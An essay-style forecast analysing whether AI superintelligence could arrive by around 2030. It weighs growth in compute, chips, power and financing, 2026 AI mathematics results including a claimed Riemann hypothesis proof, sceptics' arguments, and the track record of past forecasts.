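Growth of 16-fold instead of 625-fold would slow the growth of effective compute by only about a third, because algorithms would still be improving. A constant budget would halve the pace. The real slowdown would be larger, since the search for better algorithms also needs chips.

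### Chips and memory

By the end of 2025, the world had bought AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, which analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the computing power then running. Total capacity tripled in 2025. If the two companies kept quadrupling their capacity each year while the world's kept tripling, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

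The two labs have less room to grow according to more recent figures. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total compute also settles at 2.5-fold growth a year and the two labs keep quadrupling theirs annually, they would use half of all AI compute between the end of 2027 and mid-2028, and all of it by about the end of 2029. Google and Meta need chips for their own models, so the two labs' growth would have to slow well before then.

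Chip supply can still jump. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

Memory matters most for running AI, because a chip must fetch large parts of the model from memory to write each new word. Faster arithmetic helps little if the data arrive slowly. An Epoch AI index of capacity to run AI agents, which includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. The chips being sold are therefore not falling behind on memory, but a shortage of memory parts could still limit how many chips manufacturers can finish.

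Rental prices suggest that demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. They usually fall by about 30% a year, but Todd found that they rose by 30% over four months in early 2026.

### Power and places to build

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year until the end of 2030, the company would need about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. McKinsey, a consultancy cited by The Information, projects that AI data centres worldwide will need up to 156 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI expects its growth to slow, with capacity reaching the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

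Building this quickly requires land that already has a large grid connection, permits and equipment. Such sites are scarce, so Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are working with several developers. Five of their projects total 1.43 gigawatts.

Local opposition may now matter as much as engineering. American voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Losing that capacity would seriously hurt the companies but delay AI for a fairly short time. If yearly additions would otherwise grow 2.5-fold, getting only 70% of the planned additions would put the industry about five months behind. The delay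 would be much longer if states kept refusing permits in 2029 and 2030.

The size of single sites matters because training is simpler when the chips are close together. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. That is slower than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so labs can't sustain that growth indefinitely just by using all of the largest data centre. They would have to train for longer, use the chips more efficiently or link several sites.

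Data centers are large enough for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, as the largest in November 2026. SpaceX's target for the year was the equivalent of 1.4 million H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in three months. That is eight or nine times as many as Grok 4 took and about as many as *AI 2027* assumed for its fictional Agent-1.

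### Who pays?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said a gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion, and Anthropic's contracts suggest he is about right. Investors committed $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of computing systems and lent $15.2 billion for the five building projects, which comes to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt.

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the top labs can no longer increase their share of the total, quadrupling their compute every year would require spending to more than double each year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter the size of the US economy. Nobody would invest that much unless AI was already making the economy grow far faster than it does now.

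In 2025, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argued that scaling was likely to continue through 2030 despite needing unprecedented infrastructure. By May 2026, Epoch was less optimistic about the rate, writing that compute growth is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", though it saw no reason to expect progress to hit a wall in 2029. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would still add chips each year, and the chips would still improve.

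The big technology firms have paid for most of the building so far, but their spare cash is running out. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing that spending, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

The labs' own spending is growing even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has tripled. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year, which its revenue, over $47 billion a year as of May, could roughly cover before salaries. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its annualized revenue was about half that in February and has grown since.

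A lab's spending commitments can look reckless when it signs them but modest soon afterwards if its revenue grows quickly. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. If its five-year lease on the computing systems repays all the debt behind them, the lease costs about $7 billion a year before interest. That was nearly all of the company's revenue at the time of the announcement, but only about 15% of it by May. If revenue stopped growing, the next set of commitments would not become easier to afford in this way.

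### What the market fall of November 2026 changed

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It based this on how Anthropic had paid for those systems. A separate company borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the loans. Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion borrowed without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%. Google gave similar support to the lenders who financed the buildings.

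Three months later, borrowing had become much more expensive for weaker companies. By 25 November the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had risen to almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). At 18%, the annual interest on $50 billion of debt, enough for one gigawatt, would be $9 billion, compared with $2.9 billion at 5.75%. Few data centres could earn enough to pay that. Anthropic's lenders were relying on a safer borrower than CoreWeave, but stronger companies were affected too. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring against a default by Alphabet, Google's parent, had reached a record.

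Broadcom and Google supply customers whose payments they also guarantee, so if demand for AI fell, they would lose sales and have to cover missed payments at the same time. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank has warned about such circular links.

Anthropic raised $91 billion when it went public on 19 November, and it keeps that money even though its shares had fallen to 11% below the offering price six days later. But if its quarterly compute spending keeps quadrupling each year from $10 billion, the next four quarters will cost about $102 billion, more than the offering raised. OpenAI is more exposed to falling share prices because it still has to raise more money. Shares in its investor SoftBank fell 14% in a day over fears that OpenAI would struggle to do so.

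The fall threatens the computing planned for 2028 more than that planned for 2027. Lenders had already committed the money for Anthropic's systems and planned to release around $24 billion of it by summer 2027 as the equipment arrived. But Broadcom and its partners described that deal as the first of a series that would pay for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the computing systems alone would cost about $700 billion, 20 times the first deal, and most of that would have to be borrowed from investors who had become far more suspicious of AI debt.

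### Before about 2030, or much later

If inputs can't keep growing at this rate, superintelligence is more likely to arrive in the years before they slow than in the years after. Suppose it requires an unknown number of further tenfold increases in effective compute. If training compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, which gives 4.3 tenfold increases in the four years to the end of 2030. If compute then grows only 1.3-fold a year, and efficiency takes two years to triple because labs can no longer expand their experiments, the next 4.3 tenfold increases take 12 years.

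A forecaster who thought superintelligence equally likely to arrive at every point on that path would give each year before the end of 2030 about three times the chance of each later year. So if it hadn't arrived by then, the forecaster should expect a long wait. This argument doesn't by itself make arrival by 2030 likely. If the path might be twice as long, the chance of arrival by 2030 falls from a half to a quarter, though each year until then is still more likely than each later one.

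The slowdown may be gradual. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that training compute will grow fairly fast until 2029–2031, when each leading company might have five gigawatts for training and spend about $100 billion a year on compute in total. After that, it predicts that compute will grow little faster than chips get cheaper. A company with twice the revenue Anthropic had in May could pay $100 billion a year, but another tenfold increase would bring the bill to $1 trillion a year, as much as the whole industry now spends.

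In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord said he expected an appreciable slowdown sooner, starting in 2027. He argues that models have improved since 2024 partly because labs let them reason for longer before answering. Unlike training, which a lab pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task. Labs can multiply a small cost by ten once or twice, but eventually the AI costs more than a person or uses up the available chips. If longer reasoning explains most of the recent gains, *METR Time Horizons* notes, progress will soon return to its pre-2024 rate.

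That would slow the rise in the best score on the capabilities index to about 8 points a year, from 14 or 15 now. The score would reach about 200 at the end of 2030, compared with nearly 230 at the current rate. The gain from late 2026 to the end of 2030 would be somewhat smaller than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

Ord is right that this method has a limit, but labs may not reach it in 2027. In Todd's example, an AI agent does an hour of programming for about $0.30, while a person does it for $30. For work like this, the agent's cost could rise a hundredfold before the person became cheaper. Capacity for running agents has also been growing much faster than raw computing power. Labs will reach the limit sooner on hard research problems, where agents already run for days and use thousands of dollars' worth of AI.

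### Could better algorithms and AI labour replace more chips?

The main counterargument to these limits is that labs may need fewer extra chips if AI helps them find better algorithms. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's pace of progress to double, which partly supports this argument. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, the doubling would mean that algorithms now improve three times as fast. Anthropic could then stop increasing its training compute and still progress 1.5 times as fast as it used to.

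But Anthropic was still adding compute quickly. Nobody has observed a leading lab progress at this pace with a fixed number of chips, so METR's finding can't show that algorithms would keep improving at the faster rate if chips ran short.

The speed-up may also have come from a gain that a lab can make only once. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later. If Anthropic was getting the same benefit later, AI labour had little to do with its speed-up. Anthropic could have got this benefit without faster growth in total training compute by moving compute from ordinary training to reinforcement learning. Ord expects this sort of gain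 to run out.

Some evidence fits this account. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an account that people made the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview without significant help from the AI of the time. But that model came early in the period, and METR thinks AI's share of the speed-up has grown since.

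AI labour doesn't have to replace growth in compute before 2028, because most of the chips for the next year or so are already on order. If OpenAI meets its forecast for 2027, it will end that year with about ten times the computing power it had at the end of 2025. If AI learned to do all of OpenAI's research in 2029, it could use those chips even if the company had built nothing more after 2027.

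## Why do some forecasters expect decades rather than years?

Even a lab with enough chips may not know how to build AI that is better than people at nearly everything. Forecasters who expect this to take decades mostly accept that AI has become very good at mathematics and programming, but they doubt that the same methods will soon work for everything else. Some also argue that businesses would take decades to make full use of better AI. Slow adoption is weak evidence against superintelligence by 2030, because a lab could build it years before other companies learned to use it.

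AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, but a superintelligence must also outdo people at work that nobody can check quickly. The case for a late date now depends on this difference, because the broader claim that language models can only repeat what people already know is no longer plausible. In 2026, AI did original mathematics that leading mathematicians had thought might be decades away.

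### How far AI got in mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch added the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43.

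OpenAI then moved from test questions to open problems. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, each solved a well-known and important problem. Others counted fewer results, perhaps because several manuscripts can concern the same one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, counted 372. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient program can improve even slightly on the best known approximate method.

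Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. It states that, apart from the negative even integers, every input where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, prime numbers are spread very evenly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the number of primes up to *n* then differs from a simple estimate by not much more than √*n*. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The error is 130, well below the square root of one million, which is 1,000.

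### Is the Riemann proof real?

Reports in late November disagreed about what Claude had done. Some described a full proof, while Raj said mathematicians were still examining the claim. Outlook India reported only that Claude had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% and called the hypothesis unsolved.

These reports seem to describe different stages of the work. In August, Anthropic said it was working on the problem with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The improved bound probably comes from that earlier work and appears to be on the share of zeros proven to lie on the line, for which the previous record was about five-twelfths, or 41.7%. In October, another AI result showed that every relevant zero is within 3/8 of the line, whereas people had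 previously proved only that the distance is less than 1/2. The full proof followed on 20 November.

Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The result could still have been wrong in two ways. The code might have proved a statement that only looked like the Riemann hypothesis, or a bug in Lean might have let a false step through.

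The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, ruled out both to their satisfaction within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs then accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The organisations certified the proof on 21 November, before Raj's article appeared.

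The proof has since become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines, and a day later the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had finished checking this version, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had also claimed that his written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

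By early December, computers had verified the proof, but nobody had published a complete account in a journal that people could follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two attempts, each more than 1,000 pages long and written largely with AI. It reports that no independent mathematician had fully reviewed either one, and that nobody had documented a serious error. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, recounts that a physics student's widely shared claim to have refuted the proof did not convince the experts. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay.

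### How much of it did the human do?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and calls it "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that Claude could not have done it alone and that the proof is no sign of AGI. If AGI had arrived, he reasons, nobody would have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide the work.

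Alpöge's own account partly supports this. He found a way to combine two very different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then steered Claude towards the full problem, where something similar might work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that Claude then "began to leave me in awe" with dozens of technical advances, some of them beyond his own command of the mathematics. A person chose the direction, as people still do for most AI research at the labs, and the AI did much of the rest at a level few people could match.

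Other results in 2026 seem to have needed less guidance. Alex Turner told NDTV that OpenAI's models had solved several decades-old problems after working for a few hours, which leaves little time for a person to guide them. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow, but it is less clear how much guidance that result needed. The company used 10,000 AI agents, but a rival mathematician said the agents had followed the same route he and Alpöge were already taking.

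Marcus also wrote that the Riemann proof might be neither useful nor technically innovative, and that nobody had drawn general lessons from it. This part of his argument already looks weaker. He relied on the figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge withdrew the next day. Within about ten days, Rubinstein had explained the central argument in 15 steps and shown that it connects prime numbers to elliptic curves in an unexpected way. Two days was too soon to conclude that there was little to learn from the proof, and mathematicians may take years to decide how much they can learn from it.

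The timing should also make people less confident about which abilities are far off. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. People had named the hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, so sceptics can't explain this result, as they could those before November, by saying that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

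### Why checking matters so much

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Many sceptics could accept this and still doubt that AI will do as well at things nobody can definitely test.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who left Meta to found a company that is developing a different kind of system, has made a related argument mathematically. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. In lectures from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that if each token has a probability *e* of leading the answer astray, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

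P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

However small *e* is, this falls towards zero as answers get longer. But the formula holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose a model gets 1% of a task's 1,000 steps wrong, but corrects every mistake that it or a checking program catches.

| Share of mistakes caught | Chance that all 1,000 steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 90% | 37% |
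| 99% | 90% |
| All | 100% |

Lean catches every faulty step, so a model that makes frequent mistakes can keep trying until the whole proof passes, and can produce millions of lines without an error. LeCun's formula therefore fails for mathematics, but it still describes the danger in long tasks where mistakes go unnoticed.

Mathematics also provides evidence for this difference. In November Aaronson noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had turned out to be wrong. The models were also much worse at explaining their proofs than at producing them, and Lean can't check explanations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's paper on it so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. She also found many of its citations irrelevant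 or confusing. Alpöge thought his own attempt at a readable version was unfit to publish.

But this weakness may not last long. Within days of the Riemann announcement, Claude had helped produce a version of the code for human readers, and Rubinstein used three companies' AI tools to write the first 265 pages of an explanation. His draft was incomplete, and he judged what a reader would need, but the models were useful for explaining the proof when someone competent directed them.

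### Where AI is still weak

Creative writing may be the clearest example outside mathematics. thezvi describes AI as "remarkably bad" at it, even while celebrating breakthroughs in several sciences that week. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who has tried hard to get good prose from the models, gives them the lead-up to a scene from an obscure detective novel and asks them to continue it. She finds they do better when asked to predict the next passage than when asked to write it, because a request to write brings out their worst habits. So the models can write better than they usually do, and part of the problem may be how companies train them.

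The same discussion shows why such abilities are hard to train. Piper thought OpenAI's Astra was easily the best writer, while the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks praised Google's Gemini Neon. If experienced users can't agree on which model writes well, a company can't easily build an automatic test that rewards good writing.

AI systems also struggle with long computer tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Outlook India summarises it, found that they still make basic mistakes on projects with many steps. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the longer research tasks in October, though their success rate had at least doubled since March. Shopping by AI agents also grew 80-fold in three months, according to thezvi, which suggests that ordinary customers had begun to trust agents with simple errands, but the total was still too small to affect the economy.

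Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) distinguishes deductive fields, which AI may master first, from experimental sciences, where ideas must still be tested in the real world. An AI can't find out by reasoning alone whether a new drug damages the liver. However, human scientists have to wait for the same experiments. To be superhuman at drug discovery, an AI would only have to choose better experiments than the best people do and learn more from the results. Slow experiments would limit how quickly it cured diseases, but it could already be a better scientist than any human. They would do more to delay superintelligence itself if the AI needed thousands of experimental results to become good at the work in the first place.

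### Can AI learn on the job?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still lacked several things an employer expects from an employee, including the ability to keep learning. A company normally stops changing a model's internal settings when training ends. After that, the model's only information about a particular workplace comes from its context, which is the text it can process at once, and any notes it can look up.

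Suppose a person and an AI agent start work in the same company's accounts department. In the first week, the agent is faster and makes fewer mistakes. By the sixth month, the person knows which supplier always sends the wrong form, which manager to ask about it, and which written rules nobody follows. The agent has notes on some of this, but it has to find the right one each time, and it wrote down only what seemed important when it made them.

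The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests a small part of this ability. It gives the player unfamiliar video games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The lower score is the fairer comparison with other companies' models. But because better software for managing memory raised the same model's score by 37 points, at least some of the inability to learn may be an engineering problem that companies can solve without inventing a new kind of AI.

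Working out the rules of a game is still far easier than learning how a hospital runs. The work on the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, and Alpöge could keep track of the overall plan. It is unknown whether an agent could do that alone over a year.

However, superintelligence may not require an AI to learn as people do. The AI Futures Project's definition of an AI that matches top experts allows it three months to prepare for its jobs. A lab could use that time to train a model on a company's records, even if the model learned nothing from day to day afterwards. Karpathy's estimate also points to about 2035, which is later than 2030 but much earlier than forecasts of several decades.

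### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

LeCun goes further. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He believes an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world, learned largely from video and other sensory data, to predict the consequences of its actions. Long before anyone explains gravity to them, children learn that an unsupported cup will fall, and LeCun thinks text alone can't teach this properly.

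If LeCun is right, progress could stall until somebody develops the alternative, and nobody knows how long that would take. But superintelligence has to cover only cognitive tasks, so an AI might qualify even with a poor sense of how cups fall. Language models could also help researchers build the system he has in mind. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a change of method before superintelligence, and that change may or may not take many years.

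Marcus has long argued that neural networks, the type of system behind language models, need to work together with programs that follow explicit rules. The Riemann proof partly supports him, because Claude proposed the steps and Lean, one such program, checked them. But this doesn't strengthen the case for a late date, because Lean already existed and Claude could use it without being redesigned.

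Turner agrees with the sceptics about the present state of AI but thinks superintelligence could be only 12 to 18 months away. He calls AI's current abilities "spiky", already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but sometimes lacking common sense. He thinks AI will get better at strategy when companies give it jobs that demand it, such as running a business. That is plausible, but a business takes a long time to produce clear results, and luck affects them. A model can attempt thousands of proofs in the time it takes to find out whether one pricing decision was wise.

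### How slowly do gains reach the economy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to change how they operate, which is usually the slowest part.

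Software companies offer a recent example. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This can happen if coding used to take about 36% of the work behind each release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast, and changing nothing else, raises releases by 30%. The rest of the work is deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing what breaks. Downloads are a separate problem, because customers have only so much use for new software.

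Surveys of businesses also show slow adoption. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that pace, the share would take almost ten years to reach 80%, or about seven if adoption follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points.

Larger companies are expanding their use of AI agents faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

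Firms' use of AI can grow much faster than the share of firms using it, because a company that asks a chatbot to polish a letter counts the same as one that hands its customer service to AI agents. The revenue of the AI companies grew far faster than a rise in that share from 18% to 22% implies. The comparison with electricity could also fail, because an AI as capable as a skilled employee could help to reorganise an office, which a motor could not do for a factory, or simply take over an employee's email account and tasks. Regulation, legal liability and people's reluctance to trust machines would still slow adoption.

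Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, superintelligence could exist in a lab in 2030 while most offices look much as they do now. Slow adoption would delay its invention only indirectly, by reducing the revenue labs need to pay for the chips they plan to install in 2028 and later, and by limiting their access to real workplaces, where they need to collect data on skills they can't train with automatic tests.

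Another part of their essay does concern whether superintelligence can exist. They argue that chance plays such a large role in some tasks, such as predicting elections, that AI could never do meaningfully better than well-trained people. They are right that some tasks have a ceiling. For example, no machine can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses. If many tasks are like this, no AI could meet the AI Futures Project's strict definition of superintelligence, because it could not be far better than people who are already close to the limit. But most definitions allow exceptions, and AI that was far better than people at science, engineering and business would still count as superintelligence.

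### How many different abilities does human work need?

Ege Erdil has made the most detailed argument for a wait of several decades. In April 2025, he published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and told Patel that he expected AI able to do any remote job around 2045. He thinks people underestimate how many different abilities ordinary work requires, because they barely notice the ones that come easily to them, such as following a messy project for months or seeing that a number looks wrong. Computers beat people at arithmetic, then at chess and now at parts of mathematics, all of which people find hard, but after each success much ordinary work was still beyond them.

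When machines take over part of a job, the remaining parts often take up more of people's time and limit how much further output can rise. Erdil expects the same of AI research, which is one reason he doubts that software could keep accelerating its own progress. He also expects compute to become harder to expand before AI has acquired all the abilities it lacks.

How much his argument should delay a forecast depends on whether AI acquires these abilities separately or together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence requires 20 broad abilities and that AI has a 90% chance of mastering each one by the end of 2030. If the chances are independent, AI has only a 12% chance of mastering all 20 and a 39% chance of mastering at least 19. If a single advance would bring all of them, the chance of mastering all 20 is 90%. Two forecasters who agree about every ability could therefore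 give superintelligence very different chances.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI abilities improve together. Epoch AI's capabilities index summarises dozens of benchmarks fairly well with one number, which suggests that many do. But the index can't show whether abilities that are hard to test improve too, and even within OpenAI's own research, agents were far better at some types of task than at others.

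In another 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett predicted that AI would automate much of the wider economy before it could fully automate research. So far, AI seems to be advancing in the opposite order. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August 2026, when fewer than a quarter of US firms used AI at all. This is evidence against their prediction, but it isn't conclusive, because leading a task under supervision is far from fully automating it, and firms may be slow to adopt AI that could already do much of their work.

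### Is intelligence still what AI lacks?

Alexandr Wang of Meta draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He starts with December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Wang argues that these problems demand far more raw ability than most engineers or business professionals use at work. Models still failed at ordinary jobs, he says, because they lacked knowledge of the field, context and practical experience. Companies supplied much of this over the next two years, and the models became good at programming, cybersecurity and tasks with many steps.

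He expects this to happen again on a larger scale. He thinks AI research is clearly less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so the models must already be intelligent enough to automate it. If practical skill again lagged raw ability by about two years, AI would be superhuman at practical research around the end of 2028.

Wang's example is evidence that practical skill can follow mathematical ability quickly. But the skills that improved most are ones where software can often check for success, such as whether a program passes its tests or an attack gets into a computer system. His example doesn't show how quickly skill would follow in management, teaching or choosing research projects. It also ranks tasks by how hard people find them, which has often been a poor guide to what is hard for machines. According to Understanding AI, AI could solve the toughest mathematics problems and still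 struggle to plan a wedding.

Wang and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, because both think AI lacks much practical, specialised ability that has little to do with solving puzzles. Wang thinks companies can supply it in a few years because a sufficiently intelligent system learns each new field quickly, while Erdil thinks each field will need its own data, tools and trial and error. If models begin to need far less training data for each new kind of work, Wang will look right, and a forecast of 2045 will be hard to defend.

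### Which arguments apply to 2030?

| Critic | Main claim | What it concerns | Date stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | AI still depends on expert guidance and is not AGI | Whether superintelligence is close | Nov 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Language models can't lead to human-level intelligence | Whether it will exist by 2030 | Sept 2026 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Agents lack abilities such as continual learning | Whether it will exist by 2030 | Oct 2025 |
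| Ege Erdil | Work requires too many different abilities | Whether it will exist by 2030, and its effects | April 2025 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations change slowly | Mostly its effects | April 2025 |

Marcus is the only one in the table who spoke after both METR's report on Anthropic and the Riemann proof, and he kept his position on AGI. The others were not responding to either event. LeCun would probably still object, because he rejects this type of system whatever it achieves in mathematics. Karpathy and Erdil gave dates that depend on how fast AI acquires particular abilities, and it has acquired several of them since they spoke. Their 2025 estimates are therefore weaker evidence about 2030 than the reasons they gave.

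## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Most people who forecast AI progress in 2025 and early 2026 expected it to be slower than it was. Some leaders of AI companies overestimated it, promising things that came late or haven't come at all. Both findings mostly concern short-range questions, such as test scores and revenue. No forecast of superintelligence has come true. A few have already failed, but most forecasters give dates that are still in the future.

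### How each group did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) makes the broadest comparison, checking forecasts against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

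Many of Todd's numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025. The panel puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
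| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (all frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

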